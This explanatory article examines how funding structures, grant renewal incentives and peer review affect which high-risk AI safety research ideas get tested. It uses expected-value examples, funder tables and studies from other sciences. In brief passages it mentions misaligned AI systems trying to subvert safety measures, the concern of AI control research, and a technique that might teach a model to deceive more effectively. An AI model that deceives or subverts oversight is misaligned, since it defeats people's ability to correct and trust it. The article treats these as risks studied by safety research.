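# How funding and careers decide which high-risk AI safety ideas get tested

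## What a high-risk research idea is and who pays to test one

AI safety research tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its technical branches include *alignment* research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, and *interpretability* research, which tries to understand what happens inside an AI model. *AI control* research looks for ways to keep AI systems safe to use even if they are not aligned. Much of this work is steady engineering. Arb Research, which publishes an annual survey of the field, estimated that more than 500 full-time posts, mostly in companies, go to adjusting existing models through further training.

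A *high-risk idea* is a research hypothesis that will probably fail but would be very valuable if it turned out to be true. Science agencies call work on such ideas "high-risk, high-reward research". Several countries have set up programmes for it, and the OECD's *Effective policies to foster high-risk/high-reward research* draws on a survey of them. Applicants seem to understand the risk. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* surveyed applicants to one such programme, and a large majority thought it likely that their project might not succeed as planned.

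The risk in a high-risk research idea is that the research will come to nothing, not that it will endanger the public. The two are easy to confuse in a field that studies dangerous technology. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, compare the cost of a research project to the price of a lottery ticket. Most failed projects do no damage beyond the researcher's time and the equipment used, so the cost of the test usually caps the loss, while the gain can be very large. But being unlikely to succeed does not make an idea valuable. In financial markets, prices adjust until riskier assets offer higher returns. Science has no such mechanism, as Franzoni and Stephan point out, and many unlikely hypotheses would be worth little even if they were true.

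### Low odds, unknown odds and work that is hard to judge

Suppose a method has worked about 20% of the time. A new project that uses it will probably fail, but a funder knows roughly how likely it is to succeed. Fifty such projects should yield about ten successes, and if those are valuable enough, they justify funding all fifty. *Hits-based giving* applies this reasoning. A funder backs many projects, expecting most to fail and a few large successes to make up for the failures.

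Suppose two projects are each given a 20% chance of success. The first estimate is based on the record of similar projects, while the second is a reviewer's guess because nobody has tried anything similar. Franzoni and Stephan use this pair of cases to separate risk from what economists call ambiguity, where the odds are unknown. Experiments on choice under uncertainty have repeatedly found that most people prefer known odds. A reviewer can therefore mark down an unfamiliar idea without believing that it is less likely to work.

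Their main example is IceCube, a neutrino detector buried in the ice at the South Pole. The physicists who proposed it in the 1980s assumed they would find clear, bubble-free ice around 500 metres down, but it was about 1,000 metres deeper. No reviewer could have meaningfully estimated the plan's chance of success, because nobody knew enough about deep ice. The US National Science Foundation began with a $50,000 grant to study the ice's optical quality. Small grants like this can turn a guess about the odds into an estimate well before anyone has to pay for the full test.

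For most new ideas in AI safety, the odds of success are probably unknown. The field is young and few of its methods have a long record. Failed attempts in any science often go unpublished, so the existing record over-represents successes.

*Legible work* is work whose quality or progress an outsider can judge quickly, for instance from a paper or a benchmark result. Legibility is separate from the chance of success. An experiment with a 5% chance of success can be legible if anyone can see at the end whether it worked, while a theoretical project with good prospects can be illegible because only a handful of specialists can follow it. The Good Science Project's *A new institute for neglected research* argues that policy debate equates high-risk research with "moonshots", projects with extremely ambitious goals, and so omits work whose value is hard even to recognise. Surveys of AI safety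 have a similar gap. Arb Research tries to include early-stage, illegible work but concedes that it mostly fails and ends up with things one could already write a paper about.

Wei Dai's *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) applies the word "legible" to problems instead of to work. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would probably not deploy an AI system while it remained open. Dai argues that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk, since solving them removes a reason to delay deployment. The argument depends on leaders holding back when they can see an unsolved problem, and competition between companies gives some reason to doubt that they would. It also concerns which problems deserve attention, which is a separate question from whether an idea is high-risk, because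 a high-risk idea can address a problem that everyone understands.

Novelty is also not a reliable sign of risk. The immunologist James Allison spent years on one approach to cancer treatment while drug companies showed no interest and related approaches failed. The US approved the resulting drug in 2011, and Allison shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. Franzoni and Stephan see his persistence as the gamble, and a researcher who stays with an unfashionable line of AI safety work may be taking a similar one.

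### An example from each branch

One long shot in alignment is to build AI systems that *satisfice*, meaning they aim for a good enough result instead of the highest possible score. Training usually pushes a system to maximise some measure of success. If the measure is slightly wrong, a very capable system that maximises it may produce results that nobody wanted. The hope is that a satisficing system would stop earlier and do less damage. Arb Research describes this approach as partly a way of limiting losses and partly a "moonshot" at a recipe for fully aligned AI, which is the high-risk part.

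One ambition of interpretability research is to reverse engineer a whole model. Researchers would break it into interacting components, describe exactly what each one computes, and check each description by intervening on the component and watching the effect. If this worked for a large model, they could predict its behaviour in situations it had never encountered, and perhaps change its goals safely. But the method might not work at that scale, or the model might have no inner structure simple enough for a person to use. Franzoni and Stephan draw the same distinction for experiments in general, between the risk that the method fails and the risk that the thing sought isn't there. The project succeeds only if the method works and the structure exists, so its chance of success is the product of the two probabilities. If they were 50% and 20%, for example, it would be 10%. Despite these risks,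 reverse engineering has grown into a *research agenda*, a line of work with shared questions and methods that several researchers can join.

AI control aims to get useful work out of AI systems that are misaligned and trying to subvert safety measures, while preventing sabotage. A proposal to do this with systems much more capable than their overseers would be a high-risk idea, because it would be hard to do and would matter most if alignment had failed.

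### The steps from idea to test

Between having an idea of this kind and knowing whether it works, a researcher usually passes through six steps.

1. **Estimate.** Someone judges how likely the idea is to work, what it would be worth, and what a test would cost.
2. **Proposal.** The researcher writes the idea up for a manager or a funder, often in answer to a *request for proposals* (RFP), a public call that names the topics and criteria a funder will consider.
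3. **Funding or a job.** A *grantmaker*, a person who investigates proposals and recommends which to fund, backs the project, or an employer gives the researcher time for it. Newcomers often start in a *fellowship*, a mentored programme that usually lasts a few months.
4. **Compute and model access.** The researcher obtains processing power and a suitable model. Interpretability work in particular needs a model's internal parameters, which the leading companies do not release for their best systems.
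5. **Experiment.** The researcher runs the test, and often has to repair the method along the way.
6. **Published result.** Others learn what happened. If a failed test stays private, someone else may pay to run it again.

A *backlog* is the set of ideas that someone has written down and judged promising but nobody has yet tested. An idea can stop at any step toward being tested, and the steps interact. For example, a grant that covers a salary is of little use to someone who cannot get the compute. Some funders therefore offer several kinds of support together. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, combines grants with access to computing infrastructure and mentoring from the institute's scientists, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* (2026).

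### Who pays

*Frontier AI companies*, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. They pay for safety research through their own staff and computers, but the amount is hard to establish from outside. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a 2023 post later updated with figures for 2024, multiplied the size of each company's safety team by the average salary, then doubled the result to cover overheads. The combined estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture was about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

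That estimate is now badly out of date. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone used at least $5.9 billion of computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has now also published a figure for safety's share. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because work that helped safety and capability equally was counted as capability work.

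If the 6% share applied to the whole $5.9 billion, safety computing would come to roughly $350 million in six months. The true figure could be much lower, because that total also includes everyday internal use and full training runs, to which the 6% may not apply. Even so, one company's safety computing may rival the budgets of the largest charitable funders. However, the money is not open to outside proposals. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* notes that safety research at Anthropic also competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. The company's draft prospectus gave no total for safety spending.

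Philanthropic funders matter most to people outside the companies. The table below uses figures from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund is itself a funder and runs a platform for *regranting*, in which individuals get their own budgets and make grants without committee approval.

| Funder | 2025 giving | Expected 2026 giving | Basis of the 2026 figure |
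|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Funder's stated plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Funder's target, since taken off its website |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Funder's stated maximum, other causes included |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations, main round only |
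| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Funder's forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | ~$15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | ~$0 | $11M | Extrapolated from January to October |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | ~$10M | Estimate from a pledge over several years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Extrapolated from January to October |
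| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Money left by the fund it replaced |

Among the 2026 figures, only the Survival and Flourishing Fund's is based on a published list of grants. The 2025 figures are firmer, but the Tactical Opportunities Fund's $15 million is also an estimate, and Coefficient Giving's $409 million is the sum of two funds in its public database. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, uses a narrower definition in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and reports $351 million for 2025.

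The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, which somewhat overstates the total because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of it. Some of the thirteen funders in the table also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, is one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and helped to fund Lightcone Commons. Jaan Tallinn supplied the other $34 million of that round and also funds Lightcone. Because of this overlap, a researcher whose idea seems hopeless to a few people may have fewer other places to ask than the table lists. None of these totals separates spending on high-risk ideas from spending on other work, including training programmes, security and policy.

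Governments spend less on this research, at least visibly. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that the Alignment Project had more than £27 million and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. Only part of that money is public. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders also contributed. In the United States, two federal research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run AI Forge, which funds university-led work on interpretability, control and related topics. Manifund lists AI Forge's current awards at about $1.5 million each over one year.

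Universities mostly receive grants, but they also pay for research through salaries, doctoral places and buildings. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites a rough calculation that academia contributes about as much as philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, though the result depends heavily on how much loosely related work one counts. For a risky idea, the useful part of a university post may be the spare resources it provides. Franzoni and Stephan describe scientists who use money from an earlier grant to collect the first results for their next proposal, which then looks much safer to reviewers. Only people who already hold a grant can do this.

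In 2017 a researcher with a high-risk idea had far fewer places to take it than now. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the whole field, including companies, spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Spending rose to about $6.6 million in 2016, with $10.5 million forecast for 2017. Most of the money for academic technical work came through one funder, the Future of Life Institute, and Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. Schmidt Sciences, one of the smaller funders in the table, gave about as much in 2025 as the 2017 forecast for the entire field.

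## Working out whether a risky idea is worth testing

Before a researcher asks anyone for money, somebody has to judge whether the test is worth its price. The usual tool is *expected value*: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. For a research test, that gives:

> Worth of a test = (chance of success × value of success) + (chance of failure × value of a documented failure) − cost

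The value of a failed test is easy to forget. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, note that failed experiments often raise the expected returns of later research. However, a failure adds almost nothing if nobody writes it up.

Suppose two projects cost the same. The safe one has an 80% chance of a result worth 1 unit and is otherwise worth nothing. The risky one has a 5% chance of a result worth 40 units and otherwise yields a documented failure worth 0.2 units.

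- Safe project: 0.80 × 1 = **0.8**
- Risky project: (0.05 × 40) + (0.95 × 0.2) = **2.19**

The risky project is worth about 2.7 times as much as the safe one, even though it has a 95% chance of failing. If it cost more than 2.7 times as much, a funder with a fixed budget would do better to spend it on safe projects.

The estimates can be fairly wrong without changing the ranking. The risky project stays ahead as long as its chance of success is above about 1.5%, or, if the 5% estimate is right, as long as success is worth more than about 12 units. But smaller errors in both estimates can together change the ranking. If the true chance is 2.5% and the true value is 20 units, the risky project is worth about 0.7 units and the safe one ranks higher.

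### Why the researcher may still choose the safe project

Now suppose the researcher depends on a grant, which the funder renews 90% of the time after a visible success and 20% of the time otherwise.

- Safe project: (0.80 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 0.2) = **76% chance of renewal**
- Risky project: (0.05 × 0.9) + (0.95 × 0.2) = **23.5% chance of renewal**

Choosing the risky project would nearly triple the expected benefit to the field but cut the researcher's chance of renewal by more than two-thirds. A researcher who needs the income can reasonably pick the safe project while agreeing that the risky one would be better for the field.

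Rewarding big successes more generously barely helps. Even if the funder always renewed after a success, the risky project's chance of renewal would rise to only 24%. The 40 units don't affect the researcher's choice, because a renewal is worth the same to the researcher whether the result was useful or historic. As long as the funder treats all failures alike and renews successes more often than failures, the project that is more likely to succeed will always give the researcher a better chance of renewal.

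Real penalties seem milder than in this example. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied more than 100,000 grant cycles at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The riskiest tenth of projects had renewal rates 4 to 11 percentage points below those of the least risky tenth, depending on the measure of risk. However, all these projects had already won a grant, so the figures exclude any risky proposals that reviewers rejected at the start.

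A major result also brings researchers more credit. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) checked whether the extra credit makes up for the risk in biomedical chemistry. Papers that only repeated known links between chemicals averaged 8.38 citations, compared with 11.00 for papers with a new link and 12.90 for papers with a new chemical. Someone who cared only about citations should therefore pursue a new chemical only if such projects succeed at least 65% as often as routine ones (8.38 ÷ 12.90). Foster and colleagues think that unlikely, but they couldn't measure it because failed projects leave no paper to count. They also found that prize winners took these risks more often than other scientists, and they suggest that the hope of exceptional recognition explains why anyone takes them.

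A field can drift toward safe work even if nobody calculates whether risky ideas are worth testing. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates communities of labs in which successful approaches spread. Risk-taking prevailed more often when risky successes earned larger rewards. If risky work is hard to fund and publish, the labs that do it earn less credit and their approach dies out. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) adds that automation lets researchers adapt more quickly to whatever reviewers reward, which could speed up the drift.

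Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that frontier AI companies do too little safety research, partly because each company pays the upfront cost of its own work while much of the benefit goes to others.

### Why funders cannot simply reward failure

If fear of failure is the problem, a funder could promise to renew grants whatever happens, but that promise would also protect researchers whose projects failed because they did very little. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In the model, the scientific community sees only results, so it has to reward publication to keep researchers working, and researchers whose bold projects fail lose out.

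Each researcher in the model chooses how hard to work and how much risk to take. Risk, *r*, is the chance that a project yields nothing publishable even with full effort. In one numerical example, the average value of a publishable result is also *r*, so riskier projects produce more valuable results when they succeed. Expected output at full effort is then *r* × (1 − *r*), which peaks at 0.25 when *r* is one half. But when the community sets rewards to suit its own members, researchers take less risk and put in less effort, and expected output falls to about 0.203. Researchers prefer this arrangement because it shares rewards more evenly and leaves fewer of them with nothing.

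In the model, the bias against risk disappears if the community can observe effort, because it can then reward everyone who did the work. A researcher with a risky idea might therefore agree on a detailed plan in advance and keep good records of the experiments, so that a funder can tell bad luck from idleness. The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that all researchers are identical and that each runs a single project, whereas real researchers can combine a risky project with safer work.

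*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies how having a second period changes a worker's choice of method. In each period, the worker can use a conventional method with known odds, try a new method with unknown odds, or do nothing. The new method looks worse at first, but one success would make it look better than the conventional one. The sensible way to explore is to try the new method once, keep it if it works, and return to the conventional method if it doesn't.

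Let *p* be the conventional method's chance of success, *q* the new method's estimated chance before anyone has tried it, and *s* its estimated chance after one success. If the worker bears no extra cost for trying something new, exploring pays when:

> *q* ≥ *p* ÷ (1 + *s* − *p*)

Suppose the conventional method works 50% of the time, and one success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of working to 80%. The worker tries the new method first, keeps it after a success and drops it after a failure. Over two periods, this is worthwhile if the new method starts with at least a 38% chance, because the worker accepts worse odds now in exchange for information that is useful later. Over ten periods, the threshold falls to about 14%. Every success in this model has the same value, so the model explains why someone should accept lower odds in order to learn, but the case for taking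 a 5% chance of a very large benefit needs the separate argument from expected value.

An employer who wants exploration should therefore tolerate or even reward early failure, and pay well for later success. Under Manso's best contract, someone who fails first and succeeds later earns more than someone who does the reverse. Even a person who fails twice can earn more than one who succeeds first and then fails. Waiting for the second period's results also helps the employer tell explorers from idlers, because someone who really tried the new method has learned which method to use next.

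Long-term commitment, job security and prompt feedback all matter in this model, but the threat of dismissal has an ambiguous effect because it discourages idleness and also pushes people back to the conventional method. Ederer and Manso (2011), in *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the main prediction in a laboratory. Participants whose pay scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded later success explored more, and were more likely to find a new business strategy, than those on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. Outside the laboratory, a comparison of grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and NIH is consistent with this result.

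A short grant that depends on quick results is close to ordinary performance pay. A fellowship of a few months ends before there is a second period to reward. A two-year grant with a review halfway through would fit the model better, if the review gave the researcher advice and did not decide whether the money continued.

### What changes with fifty projects

A funder can spread risk across many more projects than one researcher can. If it backs 50 projects like the one in the example, each with a 5% chance of success, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92% (1 − 0.95^50). With ten projects, it is about 40%.

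One success would justify the whole portfolio. It would bring 40 units and the 49 documented failures would add 9.8, for a total of 49.8, compared with an average of 40 from fifty safe projects. So a risky idea that would probably lose one researcher a grant is a fairly safe investment for a funder with enough money and patience.

The 92% chance of at least one success holds only if the fifty projects succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that they all rest on one assumption, such as that large models have an internal structure simple enough for people to understand. If the assumption is 50% likely to be true and gives each project a 10% chance when it is, each project still has a 5% chance overall. But the chance of at least one success falls to about 50%, because every project fails if the assumption is false. In the extreme case, where all fifty projects succeed or fail as one,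 it is only 5%. The average number of successes is 2.5 in every case, but a shared assumption makes successes more likely to occur together, and several versions of the same discovery are probably worth less than several different ones.

The value of adding another safety method also depends on whether it fails independently of the others. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten cases if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add no protection.

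Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques by the conditions under which each might fail. Three cheap ones share almost all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three build on the standard way of training models and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it. A very different technique may therefore deserve funding even if it is less reliable by itself. Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory, and it rests more on argument than on experiments. Still, it gives funders a reason to ask what a proposal assumes and how many of their other projects assume the same thing.

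### The case for hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, argued for hits-based giving in 2016. It was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. In its example, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 early deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

There are three reasons to think that the best grants will often be risky. First, a few risky grants have done enormous good, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. Second, philanthropists are freer to take risks than governments and companies because they don't need profits or public approval. Third, venture capitalists already look for their best returns in risky investments.

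Open Philanthropy decided that its grants would not require strong evidence, expert agreement or a written case that could convince outsiders, since an idea that met those standards would probably have funding already. It also wanted few people involved in each decision because it thought compromise produces defensible choices but few extraordinary ones. Its staff still had to understand a field deeply and take objections seriously.

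The historical argument is the weakest of the three because successful gambles are better known than failed ones, a survivorship bias that Open Philanthropy acknowledged in a footnote. Later that year, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 for a study counting the hits. The argument from freedom is stronger because it explains why good risky projects might still lack a funder.

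EA Funds has adopted hits-based giving for its new Transformative AI Fund. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* keeps most of the 2016 reasoning but is more cautious. The funder now says that its estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and that this can be a practical reason to prefer safer grants. It also tries to fund only people with clear goals and outputs that are easy to assess. This makes failures easier to recognise, but it could exclude the early, hard-to-judge research that hits-based giving was meant to support.

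### Inflated odds, weak ideas and harmful tests

Small probabilities are easy to exaggerate. If the risky project's true chance of success is 1% instead of 5%, it is worth about 0.6 and the safe project is better. Few reviewers can reliably tell 1% from 5% for an idea that nobody has tried, and they learn slowly from experience. A funder who backs fifty such projects and sees exactly one succeed has learned little, since the probability of that result is 20% if the true chance is 5% and 31% if it is 1%.

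Choosing the option with the highest estimate makes the problem worse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their illustration, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With a hundred such options, it would be about 2.5. A funder who ranks a long list of speculative ideas will therefore tend to put overestimated ones at the top.

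Holden Karnofsky criticised this kind of reasoning five years before he wrote Open Philanthropy's case for hits-based giving. His GiveWell post *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) defends favouring strong evidence over a high but uncertain estimate. The two positions are compatible if funders adjust uncertain estimates toward what similar projects usually achieve.

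Suppose projects like the risky one are worth 0.5 on average. If a reviewer's errors are typically as large as the real differences between projects, the standard statistical adjustment moves the estimate halfway to that average, from 2.19 to about 1.35. If the errors are twice as large as the real differences, the adjusted value is about 0.84, barely above the safe project's value. If they are three times as large, it is about 0.67, which is below the safe project's value.

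A small preliminary test, like the first IceCube grant, can be more useful than further argument about the odds. If every workable idea would pass a cheap pilot and 20% of unworkable ideas would pass by luck, a pass would raise an idea's chance of working from 5% to about 21%. About three-quarters of such ideas would fail, sparing the funder the cost of testing them in full.

A related worry is that "high-risk" becomes an excuse for weak ideas. If the risky project's prize were 4 units instead of 40, the project would be worth 0.39, less than half as much as the safe one. A project can also be valuable without being risky. Azoulay and Greenblatt's example is the Human Genome Project, which was very likely to succeed. They also suggest that researchers may be overconfident, in which case some extra scrutiny of risky proposals is justified. A good proposal should explain what people would do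 differently if the idea worked, and what result would show that it hadn't. If the proposal doesn't clearly specify that result, a failure may not be worth even the 0.2 assigned to a documented failure.

Some tests can also do harm, so the calculation should subtract the chance of harm multiplied by its size. The risky project is ahead by 1.39 units, so a 1% chance of 139 units of harm would cancel that advantage. In alignment research, the harm could come from a method that seems to work. Dung and Mai discuss a technique that finds a model's internal representation of a concept such as honesty and then changes it. When developers combine this technique with further training, they may teach the model to deceive more effectively instead of making it honest.

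Coefficient Giving considers the worst plausible outcome as well as the best, and looks for projects whose worst case is acceptable. This check matters more as a portfolio grows. If fifty independent projects each have a 1% chance of causing serious harm, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of them will. Researchers have little incentive of their own to prevent this, because most of the damage would fall on other people.

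## Judging risky proposals: evidence from other sciences

Most science funders choose what to fund by asking experts to score each proposal, and researchers often complain that this system, peer review, favours safe work. Guthrie and colleagues reviewed 105 studies and concluded that grant review predicts later performance weakly at best, and that its clearest documented effect is a bias against innovative work (cited in Wang, 2026, *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*). The individual studies agree less than that summary suggests, partly because some measure risk and others measure novelty.

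### Scores for unfamiliar ideas

The best experiment comes from Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They worked with a US medical school that had received 150 short proposals for seed grants on hormone-related disease. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10, giving 2,130 scores in total. The reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or how anyone else had scored it.

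The team measured novelty by having a librarian tag each proposal with standard medical keywords, then counting how many pairs of keywords had never appeared together in a published paper. The expected score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel, a large drop given the average score of 5.7. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the drop. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

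Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work, with the closest reviewers scoring about one point below the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more flaws. Ranking the proposals by the closest experts' scores alone would have moved them by more than 30 places on average.

Because the school assigned reviewers at random, the effect of expertise is causal. But novelty can't be assigned at random, so the team could not rule out that the most novel proposals were worse.

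### Who wins grants and who keeps them

Azoulay and Greenblatt's study of NIH renewals covers real decisions on a much larger scale, but it cannot establish cause. The 4-to-11-point penalty reported earlier comes from four measures of risk and compares with an average renewal rate of about 45%.

| Measure | What counted as risky | Renewal gap between riskiest and least risky tenths |
|---|---|---|
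| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but ignore what it built on | 11.1 points |
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points |
| Pivoting | Topics new to the investigator | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | Topics that no comparable grantee had proposed | 4.0 points |

Even investigators whose approved proposal had announced a change of direction paid a similar price for making it.

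Grants on newer topics, by contrast, were more likely to win renewal, by about as much as risky ones were less likely. This seems to contradict the medical school experiment, but the two studies define novelty differently. In the NIH study, a pair of keywords counted as new for three years after it first appeared, so joining a fashionable new topic counted as novel, whereas in the experiment the pair had to be entirely new. Reviewers may well like new topics that others have already started working on and distrust those that nobody has touched.

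Some penalty for risk may be justified, but Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think this one is too large. The penalty is larger for new investigators, whose potential is hardest for reviewers to judge, and seems smaller for members of the US National Academy of Sciences. Among the grants that NIH renewed, the riskier ones also generally produced work that patents cited more often, which suggests that reviewers held risky grants to a higher standard than safe ones. However, Azoulay and Greenblatt infer risk from the papers that a grant produced, so some of the penalty may reflect disappointing results.

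The same paper considers why scientists choose risky projects. Tolerance for failure, time horizons, team structure and pay all affect that choice, and losing a grant can close a laboratory. Researchers who believe that reviewers punish risk will therefore propose safer work, even if the belief is false. In a survey of scientists who had received rapid COVID-19 funding from the Fast Grants programme, 78% said they would change their research direction "a lot" if they had steady, unrestricted money.

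European studies have found similar results. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) summarises a study by Veugelers and colleagues of the European Research Council, a large EU funder. Applicants who had published risky work won grants less often than those who had not, even if their papers were highly cited. According to *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024), the bias arises mainly in the first stage, when panel members see only a CV and a brief description of the project. Early-career researchers who won a grant then took more risks than those who were turned down, but established researchers did not. Ke and colleagues also describe a Swiss programme in which scientists with a record of novel work received lower ratings and fewer grants. Both results concern applicants' past work, and someone with a record of risky or novel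 work may still propose a cautious project.

A few studies find no penalty for novelty. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a set of 139 Austrian proposals in which human reviewers were more likely to select the ones that people had rated as novel. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was not more likely to select them. In Japan, projects funded through competition were on average more novel than those funded from institutions' own budgets, though only for high-status scientists. Teplitskiy and colleagues looked at 49 journals and found that reviewers disagreed about novel papers no more than about conventional ones. But in an experiment with 605 experienced reviewers, scores varied more for riskier projects. These results suggest that a high chance of failure is a more consistent handicap than novelty, so stressing an idea's originality in a proposal will not answer a reviewer who thinks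 it won't work.

### Longer grants with fewer conditions

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He spent nearly all his effort on it anyway, and it worked. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. He had the money to try the third project only because reviewers liked the two safer ones, and he later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended if the third had failed.

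Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) open *Incentives and Creativity* with this story and then ask what happens when a funder openly permits such gambles. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people instead of projects. At the time of the study, it appointed scientists for five years, usually renewed them at least once, and funded them for two more years if it ended their appointments. This is close to the arrangement that works best in Manso's model. The NIH grants in the comparison were shorter, tied to specific projects and less forgiving of failure.

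The study compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, weighting the second group so that its record resembled the first group's. The HHMI investigators published 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work. The extra flops are evidence that the results weren't only due to HHMI choosing better scientists, who should produce more hits and fewer flops.

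The 96% figure may be too good to be true, according to the science-policy blog Nintil. The HHMI investigators already had about 2.3 times as many top papers as the comparison group before their appointment, and the raw ratio rose only to about 2.65 by the end of their careers. HHMI also interviewed candidates, so it could act on impressions that no dataset records. The statistical model of its choices explained only 16% of the variation in who was appointed. The committee may therefore have picked people who were about to do well anyway. An alternative estimate in the same study, less affected by such existing trends, puts the increase in top papers at 43%.

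Citation counts may exaggerate the benefit further. *The missing Nobels* reports that when HHMI appoints a scientist, related papers by other people lose citations. Some of the measured gap could therefore be attention that moved from the comparison group to HHMI scientists.

Even the lower figure would be a large effect, but it might not hold if the program expanded. HHMI had about 250 investigators when Nintil's post appeared, all chosen from a narrow elite, and Azoulay himself has said it isn't clear how well the model scales. NIH's own version, the five-year Pioneer Award, has had mixed results. Experts rated its recipients' best papers above those of similar NIH grantees, but spending the same money on a random set of ordinary grants would usually have produced more citations in total. A funder who cares mostly about rare breakthroughs may find that trade acceptable.

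### Reviewing the plan and reviewing the result

Scientists face reviewers when they ask for money and again when they try to publish. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021), Gross and Bergstrom show why the first review discourages risk more than the second. In their model, a result is valuable to the extent that it changes people's minds.

Suppose an experiment could settle whether there is life on Mars, and 70% of scientists in the field are sure there is none while 30% are sure there is. A researcher in the minority expects the experiment to change the minds of 70% of colleagues, and so values it at 0.7. Those colleagues then review the proposal for funding. If each reviewer considers only what they would learn themselves, the proposal is worth nothing, because all of them already feel sure of the answer. If reviewers consider what other people would learn,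 those who doubt there is life value it at 0.3 and those who believe in it value it at 0.7, for an average of 0.42.

The same thing happens with high-risk ideas in AI safety. Suppose a researcher gives an idea a 40% chance of working and reviewers give it 5%. At the proposal stage, the reviewers' estimate counts, so the expected value of success is one-eighth of what the researcher thinks it is. Once the experiment has worked, the 5% no longer matters. Researchers who expect to surprise people can therefore benefit from doing so only after they have the result.

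The discount is appropriate if the reviewers are right about the odds. Gross and Bergstrom don't claim that either kind of review is better for science, but they suggest an easy improvement, which is to ask reviewers how far the result would shift the whole field's beliefs. Funders often don't ask this explicitly. A panel discussion can also help, since it shows reviewers where their colleagues disagree.

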